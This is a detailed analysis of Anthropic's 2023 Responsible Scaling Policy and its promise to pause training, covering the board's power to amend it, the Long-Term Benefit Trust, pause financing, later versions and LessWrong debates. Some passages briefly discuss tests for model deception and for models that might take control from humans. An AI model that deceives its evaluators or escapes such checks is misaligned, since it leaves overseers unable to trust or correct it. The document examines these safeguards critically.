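The lack of an outside judge mattered most under branch 2a, because Anthropic had a great deal to gain from choosing that branch, which let it resume training without building anything. The policy did need some way to deal with false alarms. It would not have lasted long if training had to stop every time a crude test misfired, and METR had warned that tests might not be able to catch real dangers reliably without constantly raising false alarms. In the invented example with late security, the experts finish their analysis on day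 81. If they find the test was too cautious, training can resume as soon as Anthropic has new tests and has updated the policy, perhaps four months earlier than under 2b.

Anthropic could use 2a only if it found that the buffer was more than sixfold, but it could not measure the buffer well enough to know. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. A decision under 2a would probably have rested on the same kind of evidence, while the company was losing money and falling behind its competitors.

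According to GovAI, Anthropic replaced the old policy in 2026 partly because the prospect of costly safeguards or a pause had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The main public safeguard against abuse of 2a was that Anthropic had to publish the updated policy before it resumed training. Outsiders would have seen that the tests had changed, but Anthropic did not have to show them the analysis behind the change.

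## Who could change or suspend the commitment

Anthropic's board of directors could change any part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, including the promise to pause. Version 1.0 required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and required Anthropic to publish the change before putting it into effect.

### Consultation without a veto

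The trustees could give their opinion on a change, but the board could approve it the same day even if every trustee objected. Anthropic did not commit to publishing the trustees' advice, so outsiders might never have learned of any objections.

ARC Evals, the group that became METR, thought a good policy should ensure that changes did not happen "in a rushed or opaque way". Anthropic's publication rule prevented secret changes but set no waiting period, so the company could have published a weaker security standard and resumed a paused training run the same day. It did not have to give reasons for a change except in an emergency.

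Anthropic expected most changes to be small, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test, but it did not limit the board to small changes. It used the same procedure for strengthening a safeguard as for removing one.

### Checks inside the company

The Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the Trust every quarter and list any deficiencies. Substantial failures called for an earlier report. Anthropic also promised to share the results of its safety-level tests promptly with both bodies. If a model was approaching ASL-3 while security work was running late, the trustees should therefore have known before the board asked for their advice.

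Anthropic promised other employees a procedure for reporting non-compliance, with the option of anonymity, but only "as part of reaching ASL-3". The company would run its ASL-3 tests while it was still at ASL-2, so an engineer who believed it had skipped a test or run it badly might have had no official way to report this anonymously. Anthropic later described an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the policy.

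These arrangements could help expose a breach, but they offered little protection against the board amending a rule, because conduct that the new rule allowed would no longer be a breach.

### Two escape clauses

Version 1.0 also described an "extreme emergency" in which Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, where AI was also useful in the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make the case publicly "to the extent possible".

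ARC Evals had suggested a broader clause in its 2023 introduction to responsible scaling policies because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could. The clause would let a developer continue scaling in some situations if it believed that others' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had tried everything else, including campaigning intensively for regulation. The developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

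If Anthropic had paused because its security was not ready, an American competitor with worse security might have kept training. ARC Evals' clause would then have let Anthropic resume after exhausting the alternatives, provided it admitted that its own systems now posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's own clause probably would not have let it resume, since an ordinary competitor is not much like a rogue state about to destroy the world. Anthropic's clause was harder to trigger, but it did not require such an admission.

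Anthropic could change the commitment without an emergency or any discussion with governments, because its board could pass an ordinary amendment. Anthropic never promised that only an emergency would justify a substantial loosening, although someone reading version 1.0 could reasonably have concluded this because it contrasted the emergency with the small updates Anthropic expected. Anthropic eventually dropped the commitment to pause by issuing a new version of the policy.

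### A pause until the policy changes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the launch post more than a year after it appeared. His central criticism was that Anthropic could revise the policy to require weaker safeguards, so, he argued, it had to pause only until it did so. He thought the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires" a pause might be technically true but was misleading in practice, because people took it to mean that Anthropic would stay paused until its safeguards were good enough. He doubted that it would, and wanted its leaders to tell employees how likely they were to abandon the commitments in order to stay competitive.

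One reply is that a rule nobody can change may commit a company to a mistake. Some of Anthropic's first guesses about systems nobody had yet built were bound to be wrong. If a test measured the wrong thing or a security practice became obsolete, a company that could not amend its policy would have to break it or do something pointless.

This is a good argument for allowing corrections, but Anthropic could have allowed them without making every change equally easy. For example, it could have let the board add or tighten requirements on its own but required the Trust's consent to weaken them. It could also have delayed any weakening by a few months.

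The other reply is that publicly changing its mind would damage Anthropic's reputation. It had described the promise to customers, politicians and its own staff, some of whom may have joined because of it. Amending the promise would give all of them something specific to object to, which abandoning a vague statement about caution would not. This was probably the strongest protection the promise had, but the damage to Anthropic's reputation would come mostly at once, while the harm to the company from staying paused would grow each month. Anthropic would therefore have much more reason to accept the criticism after a year's pause than after a week's.

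### The Trust's power over the board

The Trust could influence the policy less directly, through its power to choose directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published alongside the policy, the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and not to interfere in everyday business. They could, for instance, ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. A proposal to end a pause by weakening the rules would clearly have fallen within the trustees' role.

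In September 2023, the Trust did not yet hold most of this power. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who had helped design the arrangement, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Trustees who opposed an amendment at the first stage could therefore have hoped to influence one vote in five. Even after choosing most of the board, the Trust could not itself vote on an amendment. It would have to persuade its directors before the vote or replace them afterwards.

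The Trust was slow to use its power to appoint directors. It was due to elect its first in the autumn of 2023, but by the time of Greenblatt's review it had appointed only one of the three it was entitled to. The Trust had also shrunk from five members to three, none of whom had technical expertise in AI.

By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust was entitled to fill four of them. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, it had filled three, with the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive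 breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so while the seat stayed empty, Dario Amodei would have decided any three-to-three split between the Trust's choices and the other directors.

The published rules give the Trust's trustees advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but no direct veto over them. As loops read the rules, the trustees would have to block such an action through their directors. Some descriptions make the Trust sound stronger. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says it can stop company decisions. The Trust's founding agreement was still secret in October 2026, however, and might contain other powers or restrictions.

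### How independent the Trust was

The trustees were independent in that they had no shares in Anthropic and were not part of its management. The company's board chose the first five. After that, the trustees chose their own successors for one-year terms, but had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first. They could ask the company for information they reasonably needed, although Morley and colleagues noted that it could sometimes refuse, for instance to protect customers' confidential information.

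A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a "failsafe" for an experimental arrangement, and made the required majority grow as the Trust gained power because the stakes would be higher by then. The promise to pause had no equivalent protection, so it did not become harder for the board to amend as models became more dangerous.

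Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, argues that this made the failsafe impossible to assess, since a few big investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to use it. Even if they never used it, trustees who knew that stockholders could take away their powers might avoid upsetting them. The essay shows only that the public evidence was consistent with the Trust being weak, and Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing the required percentage.

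In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the Trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar had favoured the company as a trustee, but his move added to the doubts about the Trust because it is harder to rely on overseers' independence if the company they oversee may later hire them.

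The trustees' expertise also changed further. The original five included the safety researcher Paul Christiano. By October 2026, the only original member left was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because the board might justify amending the commitment by saying that a test had been too cautious, and trustees would need technical advice to challenge that. Greenblatt had recommended giving them their own staff so that they did not depend on information filtered through the chief executive.

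Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise when it became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the company's filing, says that the Trust would keep control of most board seats and the seven co-founders would receive 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. This arrangement makes it easier for the founders to resist investors who oppose a costly delay, but does less to help trustees who want a delay that the founders oppose.

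### Whether anyone could enforce the promise

Anthropic gave nobody outside the company an explicit right to enforce the policy, and Version 1.0 did not say that customers, governments or members of the public could sue over a breach. In its explanation of the Trust, Anthropic wrote that only stockholders could sue directors. The Trust did not give the public a right to enforce the policy either. Morley and colleagues wrote that it served a purpose and had no particular beneficiaries, and they named only the company and certain groups of large, long-standing stockholders as able to enforce the Trust.

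Someone might still have been able to sue on other grounds, for example by arguing that Anthropic had misled its customers. But even a successful claim might have led to compensation without stopping the training run.

The law made it easier for Anthropic to keep its promise voluntarily. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against stockholders' returns. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing such a high offer, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that concern. Anthropic's directors could similarly have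 defended an expensive pause.

It is less clear how far they could have gone. In 2024, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, pointed out that directors chosen by the Trust also owed duties to stockholders. He was confident that there could be no repeat at Anthropic of what happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Greenblatt, however, thought Anthropic's board could dismiss its chief executive for the public's benefit, even at great cost to stockholders, and win in court if it had considered their interests through a reasonable process.

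A board can have the legal authority to make a decision and still be forced to reverse it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that Altman returned to OpenAI after four days, under pressure from employees and investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Anthropic's directors might have faced similar pressure if they had insisted on a long pause. They also had wide discretion to decide what benefited humanity, so they could have defended ending the pause too, by arguing that the world was safer with Anthropic among the leading developers.

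## How Anthropic planned to bear the commercial cost of a pause

A pause would have stopped Anthropic from improving its product while it still had to pay most of its expenses. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. It made the same promise for a long delay between training a model and releasing it.

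If Anthropic stopped a training run halfway, it would not yet have used the rest of the planned computing, though it might still have to pay for chips it had reserved. Having to hold back a finished model would leave the company with nothing new to sell after it had spent the whole training budget. In the invented example where a model finishes training on day 120 and goes on sale on day 270, Anthropic waits five months for its first income from that model while paying to train the successor.

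A company that spends money as fast as it raises it cannot afford to pause, even if its policy requires it to, so Anthropic needed to plan ahead. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

The policy did not state how much cash Anthropic would hold back, how long a pause it should be able to survive, or whether its investors had agreed to any of this. The launch announcement gave no figures either. A company could have claimed to comply whether it had enough money to pause for two weeks or for two years. The board and the Trust might have learned from the Responsible Scaling Officer's quarterly reports that the planning was inadequate, but outsiders had no way to check.

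### Selling existing models during a pause

Anthropic planned to keep earning money from the models it had already released. During a pause, its partners would have "continued access to their present tier of models", which would already have passed safety tests.

Anthropic's assurance at launch that its products would stay available was firmer than the policy itself. Under branch 2d, the company would have to turn away new customers if its tests had underestimated a released model, and it might also have to stop training similar models until its security was ready. If both happened, it would lose new business from its current and next models at once, when it would most need the income.

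The launch announcement's comparison with safety testing in the car and aircraft industries also makes the cost look more predictable than it was. A carmaker knows roughly how long crash tests take and can build them into its schedule and prices. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that meeting a higher safety level might require research breakthroughs, which can't be scheduled.

Much of Anthropic's business went through distribution partners, companies that offered Claude on their own platforms. Anthropic committed to checking that its contracts with them were compatible with the safety levels. Each contract had to include a way to bind the partner to "the same or similar safety measures" when it used Anthropic's models.

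The clause was there for safety, since a thief could steal a model from a badly protected partner as easily as from Anthropic, but it also had commercial consequences. If a contract had promised a partner the newest model by a certain date, a pause could have put Anthropic in breach, and a proper check should have caught this. A partner whose security was not ready could also have delayed sales on its platform after Anthropic had finished its own work. Anthropic did not publish the contracts alongside the policy, so readers could not tell whether they allowed a long delay.

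### The money Anthropic was raising

Anthropic made this promise while it was trying to raise billions of dollars to build larger models. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained the company's investor pitch deck. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes TechCrunch's report that Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. The company planned to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. It expected to spend $1 billion on this over 18 months.

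That was a large sum for the company at the time. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, a repost of the TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic was reportedly seeking $300 million in March at a valuation of $4.1 billion. This would have brought its total funding to $1.3 billion, and it had already spent some of that. Anthropic would have had to raise much more to pay for Claude-Next and also keep a large reserve.

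In the pitch deck, Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Five months later, it told the public that it might face binding safety constraints within a year or two, that is, by the autumn of 2025. If both statements were right, a pause could have come just when falling behind would do permanent damage. Pitch decks are often exaggerated, and Anthropic's leaders may not have believed the claim literally, but investors who had put money in because of it would have had good reason to object to a long pause.

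On 25 September 2023, six days after the policy took effect, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Google reportedly agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion. Together, the deals could have brought in several times what Anthropic had raised by that spring.

Anthropic's announcement, *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, said that Amazon would take a minority stake and that Anthropic's governance would not change, with the Trust continuing to guide the company "in accordance with our Responsible Scaling Policy". It also said Anthropic would test new models before releasing them. It did not mention that the policy might require Anthropic to stop training models altogether, or say when Amazon would pay and on what conditions.

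Amazon also became Anthropic's main cloud provider and supplied some of the chips for training its models. It sold access to Claude through Bedrock, its service for businesses building on AI models. A pause would have affected Amazon as an investor, a supplier and a distributor, and it could have put pressure on Anthropic in any of these roles, even without a vote on the policy. But Amazon also had reasons to be patient, since it would have kept selling the existing models and would have suffered if a dangerous one had leaked from its data centres.

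### How long the money might have lasted

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a company can afford to pause:

months of pause = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly revenue)

Only one of these numbers, monthly spending, can be estimated from the 2023 reports. Spending $1 billion over 18 months is about $56 million a month, which may be too low for the whole company because the $1 billion referred to the cost of the new model. Anthropic did not publish its cash or revenue at the time. It first disclosed its full finances in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

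If Anthropic had $500 million in cash and earned $10 million a month (both figures are invented), it would lose $46 million a month and could pause for about 11 months. The table shows how the length of the pause changes under other assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Cash | Monthly spending | Monthly revenue | Affordable pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500m | $56m | $10m | 11 months |
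| Anthropic cancels half its spending | $500m | $28m | $10m | 28 months |
| Spending has grown fourfold | $500m | $224m | $10m | 2 months |
| Spending has grown fourfold, but Anthropic also has Amazon's full $4 billion in cash | $4,500m | $224m | $10m | 21 months |

As the second row shows, a pause saves money only if the company's computing contracts let it stop paying for chips it no longer needs for training. If it has committed to paying for them, it can use them to serve customers or do safety research, but the bill stays the same.

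Growth in spending matters even more, because training runs were getting larger every year and spending was likely to grow with them. In the earlier hypothetical 150-day wait for better security, Anthropic would lose about $230 million at the 2023 rate of spending. If spending had quadrupled before the wait began, it would lose over $1 billion. A reserve that was large enough when Anthropic wrote the policy could have been far too small by the time it trained an ASL-3 model, so Anthropic would have had to keep adding to it.

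Amazon's money could have paid for a pause of nearly two years even at the higher rate, provided Amazon paid all of it in cash and kept paying after training stopped. But Anthropic had raised the money to spend, and whatever it spent on chips would not be available for a pause. In the announcement, the company said that training the best models required "extensive resources" and that the investment would equip it to continue advancing the frontier of AI safety and research.

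### Why cash is not the whole cost

The formula holds revenue constant during a pause, but customers would probably start to leave as competitors released better models. Amazon also offered other companies' models on Bedrock, so some customers could have switched without changing their cloud provider.

Suppose that revenue in the starting case falls by 10 per cent every month. Over a year, Anthropic loses about $48 million in sales, which is less than one month's spending, so its cash runs out only slightly sooner. But by the end of the year it earns only $2.8 million a month, nearly three quarters less than at the start, and has to win that business back from companies that kept improving their models.

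Anthropic depended mainly on investors' money, so the greater danger was failing to raise the next round. Investors had to believe that the company would be among the leaders in a few years. With shrinking sales, an ageing model and no date for resuming training, it would have struggled to persuade them, even with plenty of cash left. A financial plan for a pause should therefore have covered how to raise money during one, for instance by getting investors to agree in advance to keep funding the company. The policy and the Amazon announcement do not make clear whether Anthropic sought such an agreement.

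Several things would have reduced Anthropic's losses during a pause. Customers who had built products around a particular model would have been slower to leave. LexisNexis, for example, was using a version of Claude 2 fine-tuned for legal work. Anthropic could also have competed on price and speed, since running an existing model more cheaply does not make it more dangerous. If other developers had adopted the same standard, as Anthropic hoped, some of them might have had to pause too.

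By 2026, the formula no longer gave a useful answer, because Anthropic was taking in more money than it spent and so, by the formula, could pause indefinitely. Mowshowitz, summarising the prospectus, wrote that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the share sale in November raised another $81 billion.

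That would be true only while Anthropic's customers stayed, and the company had made large commitments assuming they would. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Anthropic Deepen Ties With Investment and Hardware Pact* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Mowshowitz put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had before the share sale. He also reported that the company expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

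Anthropic could therefore afford a short pause much more easily than in 2023, but a long one might have been ruinous if customers left while computing bills continued. Investors did not seem to mind a short pause. In November 2026, when Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, its current models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*) and its shares rose (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

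### What happened to the clause

Anthropic's promise to plan its finances for a pause lasted 13 months. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, still required the company to pause training in some circumstances. But it replaced the financial commitment with only a commitment to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses".

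This was a much weaker promise. Telling employees and directors that a pause might happen may make them less likely to resist it, but it does not fund salaries during the pause. Anthropic still committed to writing procedures for pausing training, running exercises to check that it was ready, and having the Responsible Scaling Officer oversee whether the policy had sufficient resources. None of these commitments required the company to have enough money to sustain a pause.

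Anthropic also dropped the explicit promise that partners would keep their current models during a pause, though it still tried to protect customers. If a released model needed stronger safeguards than were ready, Anthropic could use temporary ones that gave the same level of assurance. Among the options that were safe enough, it would choose the one that would "minimize changes to customer experience". If none was safe enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. It expected this to be rare.

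The rules for partners became more flexible too. The policy no longer required every distribution contract to bind the partner to the same or similar measures, though the Responsible Scaling Officer had to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. For ASL-3, Anthropic instead had to document how a model would meet the standard on a partner's systems, even if the partner used different safeguards. This is a sensible approach for a large cloud company with its own security, provided Anthropic documents it honestly.

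Anthropic did not explain why it had removed the financial clause. It may have continued to plan for a pause privately, or decided that such planning did not belong in a safety policy. Anthropic had promised in version 1.0 that any updates would be "noted and reflected" in the document, but the list of changes in version 2.0 covered only "the most notable". The list included several additions to the old procedural commitments but not the removal of this clause. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a detailed comparison of the two versions that Zach Stein-Perlman published the same day as version 2.0, criticised several of the changes but did not mention the removal either.

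Later versions of the policy did not restore the clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, repeated the sentence about internal stakeholders and kept the review of major contracts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, kept the contract review but dropped the sentence about stakeholders and the general commitment to pause.

In 2023, Anthropic had treated the cost of a pause as something that good financial planning could cover. By version 3.0, in 2026, it was arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research", and the world might be less safe as a result. No cash reserve can solve that problem. Anthropic had already said before it wrote the first policy that safety researchers needed access to the largest models, but it still promised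 in that policy to pause and to find the money to do so.

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying highly capable models in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It can then wait without losing much business, and the commitment lapses if it stops believing it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic might lose customers while it caught up, but only to companies with strong safeguards.

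## Whether observers in 2023 thought the conditions could stop training

In October and November 2023, AI safety researchers argued, mostly on the forum LessWrong, about whether Anthropic's policy would ever force a pause. Almost everyone involved thought advanced AI could be catastrophically dangerous, and several wanted a much stricter pause than the one Anthropic had promised. The policy's main defender was Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft it. His most persistent critics were Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Akash Wasil, who wanted more ambitious government action on AI.

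### A checklist the company could complete

Wasil and Hubinger disagreed sharply about the conditions in the comments on Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay that supported responsible scaling policies as a way to build wide agreement on conditional pauses. Wasil complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would let it continue. Hubinger replied that Wasil could not have read the policy. He quoted its commitment to pause, its definition of an ASL-3 model, and its security and red-teaming requirements. He called the conditions "very clear", though he did not think they were enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

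Habryka agreed with Wasil but made the complaint more precise. The red-teaming requirement governed release, so it could not stop training. That left the security measures, which he saw as a list of tasks that Anthropic could carry out whenever it liked. They would cost money, but they did not depend on how a model behaved. He could not imagine a situation in which Anthropic wanted to continue scaling but couldn't.

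He compared the policy to OpenAI's promise that, while training its next model, it would spend a substantial share of its computing power on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. That promise was also expensive, but calling it a commitment to pause would be misleading.

Hubinger answered that the order of the work mattered. Anthropic had to finish its security measures before it had an ASL-3 model, so if a model approached that level first, training had to stop until the measures were ready. OpenAI would have broken its promise if it had fallen behind on its alignment research, but the promise would not have required it to stop training.

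He conceded that this was a "relatively weak commitment" to pause, but thought that was appropriate because possessing a model just over the ASL-3 threshold without releasing it did not pose much risk. Habryka still thought the claim that Anthropic had committed to a pause was only barely true and gave the wrong impression.

Hubinger was right that the conditions could stop training, since a test could easily have triggered a pause halfway through the security work. But as Habryka pointed out, an ASL-3 model's behaviour could not prolong the pause once the security was ready, however alarming it looked, unless it triggered a warning for ASL-4. Anthropic could also shorten the list of tasks by amending the policy.

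The argument resumed under a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares had assessed the safety policies that companies published for the UK summit. He gave every company an F, though he said some earned a much higher F than others.

In the comments, Wasil again agreed with Habryka that the security measures were unlikely to stop Anthropic. Another commenter replied that a conditional pause was supposed to work this way, since a company that meets the standard early enough never has to pause and so has a reason to start early. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano argued that policies like Anthropic's created urgency and made a pause more likely if a company could not put its protections in place quickly enough.

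This is a good defence of the design, but it makes the rule hard to judge from outside. If Anthropic never paused, the threat of a pause might have made it prepare in time, or the list might have been so easy to satisfy that the threat made no difference.

One participant in the exchange under Karnofsky's essay thought there was a reasonable chance that the security commitments would lead to a pause, and suggested a prediction market on the question. Soon afterwards, according to Wasil, the market probability that Anthropic would pause for at least a month was 35 per cent. He said this had persuaded him somewhat that the security commitment was more concrete than he had believed. The market is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic did not have to announce a pause, but bettors evidently found a stop easier to imagine than Habryka did.

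### The IOU for ASL-4

Hubinger did accept a narrower criticism, that the policy did not yet contain any conditions, apart from security, that would stop Anthropic from training new models. Those conditions were supposed to come with the definition of ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised to write before it trained an ASL-3 model. He said this definition was important because ASL-3 had no upper limit, so until Anthropic defined ASL-4, even a model that could threaten human survival would count as ASL-3.

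In a 2023 dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt both described the policy as an IOU on the most important questions. Greenblatt thought this was "probably ok-ish", but Habryka thought the policy had no real power to constrain Anthropic.

Habryka also theorized that the gap existed because people treated these policies as binding commitments rather than as predictions of what a company would do in various circumstances. A company that could not announce a limit and later say it had changed its mind had a reason to leave out the hardest decisions, because it did not yet know what it would want to do. Greenblatt saw an advantage in making policies hard to weaken. He suggested that one document could contain both firm rules and tentative guesses, as Anthropic's did.

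Greenblatt then estimated that, if no model reached ASL-3 in the next two years, there was about a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 evaluations and some reasonably specific safety measures in that time. Habryka roughly agreed with the figure but was much more worried about the other 40 per cent. In that case, he said, the policy would have persuaded people to stop criticising Anthropic for building dangerous AI and won it the support of leaders in AI safety, even though the promised rules never appeared.

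He wanted to object immediately because he expected objections to carry less weight later. He said that most people working on AI safety already worked for AI companies, and that more and more careers would depend on staying on good terms with them. In reply, Greenblatt proposed keeping up the pressure and withholding full endorsement until the ASL-4 rules existed. He expected the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ARC Evals and some of Anthropic's own staff to hold the company to its promise.

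Wasil doubted that Anthropic would achieve much by keeping its promise to define ASL-4 later. In the comments on Soares's post, he imagined Anthropic publishing a short description of ASL-4 systems, then saying it would align them with an improved version of its current training method and strengthen its security. He read the policy as allowing training to continue on that basis. He thought a concrete commitment would require Anthropic to solve a named alignment problem and verify the solution by a stated method, or to pass a particular test with a stated accuracy.

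The commenter who had defended conditional pauses agreed that Anthropic had only promised to write the ASL-4 rules later, and predicted a controversy over whether it had got them right once it published them. Ideally, the commenter said, an independent body would have developed a standard by then that Anthropic could adopt. The commenter thought it was reasonable to write the rules a step at a time, since nobody could see very far ahead.

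Wasil's objection is stronger than the complaint that ASL-4 was undefined, because a missing definition could at least stop training. But version 1.0 said little about how demanding the definition had to be, and Anthropic would write it while wanting to continue training.

### What a clear commitment would look like

Critics also worried that people who had not studied the policy would think Anthropic had promised more than it had. In a comment on Hubinger's essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, Wasil described a "motte-and-bailey" problem, in which people advance a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. He feared that policymakers would view these policies too favourably and wouldn't realise how much companies had left to work out later.

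He would have liked a company to promise instead to run, say, five named tests for ten named dangerous capabilities, with scores and consequences attached. In his example, which used invented tests and scores, if a model scored above 20 on one test for deception, the company would stop scaling until the model scored below 10 on a second, relatively conservative test. The company would also state which safeguards it would use after an alarm and why it expected them to work. It would provide evidence that the tests would be ready in time and would err on the side of caution, and it would have a way to deal with competitors who ignored the scheme.

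By this standard, Wasil found only three main commitments in Anthropic's 22 pages: to run unspecified tests at least every time effective compute grew fourfold, to have good security before building models that could enable serious misuse, and to define ASL-4 once it had such models. He thought even the security commitment could have been clearer, and suggested that Anthropic state how much a government would have to spend to steal the model and have an independent group test this by trying to break in.

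That criticism was somewhat harsh, since version 1.0 did attach a score to its autonomy tests and set out what would happen after an alarm. But it had no equivalent score for misuse.

Habryka also objected to the name. He told Greenblatt that "Responsible Scaling Policy" implied that a company could scale responsibly and would normally continue to scale. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which companies would simply say when they would stop and resume, so that others could criticise the conditions. Greenblatt agreed that this term was better and that the existing name was misleading, but did not think the name did much harm. Simeon Campos went further in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* and proposed rebuilding the framework on established risk management.

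One commenter read the commitment as weaker than it was. Because the main commitment used the phrase "and/or", the commenter concluded that Anthropic might satisfy it by delaying releases while it continued to scale internally. This was wrong because the rules for training and for release had separate triggers, but anybody who had read only the sentence that Anthropic printed in bold could easily have made the same mistake.

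One reply to Wasil was that nobody could have written the policy he wanted. Another commenter argued that neither Anthropic nor ARC Evals had been reckless, because nobody yet knew which tests would work or how to handle competition between companies. Wasil accepted that this was a hard open problem, but thought Anthropic and ARC Evals should therefore have told governments that voluntary commitments were clearly insufficient and that regulation was needed. He also thought he could have written better commitments in a week or two with a few advisers, though he admitted that some would have been more burdensome for Anthropic and that the company might have refused them.

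Hubinger's essay defended the gaps in more detail by separating two kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and he thought developers could make these reliable with careful work. Safety evaluations measure whether a model would try, and nobody yet knew how to make those reliable. For models that might be able to take control from humans, he wanted companies to leave "an explicitly empty hole" where the safety evaluations would go, and fill it as the science improved.

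To fill this gap, he proposed a test that would require a company to prove it understood its model well enough to detect problems its other tests might have missed. He argued that if companies tried to write such a test in 2023, they would choose one that was easy to game, because no robust measure of understanding existed. In his hopeful account, governments would turn the voluntary policies into law, and a company that could not pass the eventual test would have to stop scaling until it could.

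Joe Collman, another commenter, objected that companies that put off defining the higher levels would seem to be waiting to see which standards they could meet while still scaling. He wanted them to adopt an extremely cautious default for those levels immediately, and to relax it only after outside reviewers had examined a compelling argument for doing so.

Collman's proposal deals with most of Hubinger's worry about bad tests. Even without a good test, a company can say that it will stop until it has one and name who must approve it. Version 1.0 came close to this by making the definition of ASL-4 a condition of training ASL-3 models, but it lacked the outside review.

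By the end of the discussion under Soares's post, Wasil and the commenter defending the policy agreed on what it required. The commenter still thought it fair to call the commitments concrete, but Wasil disagreed and said the way people had talked about them had led him to expect much more.

They also discussed who should bear the burden of proof. Wasil thought the framework let companies continue until someone found clear signs of danger, the opposite of how other high-risk industries worked. The other commenter was sympathetic but pointed out that a company might be unable to gather evidence of safety without the scaling that the rule forbade.

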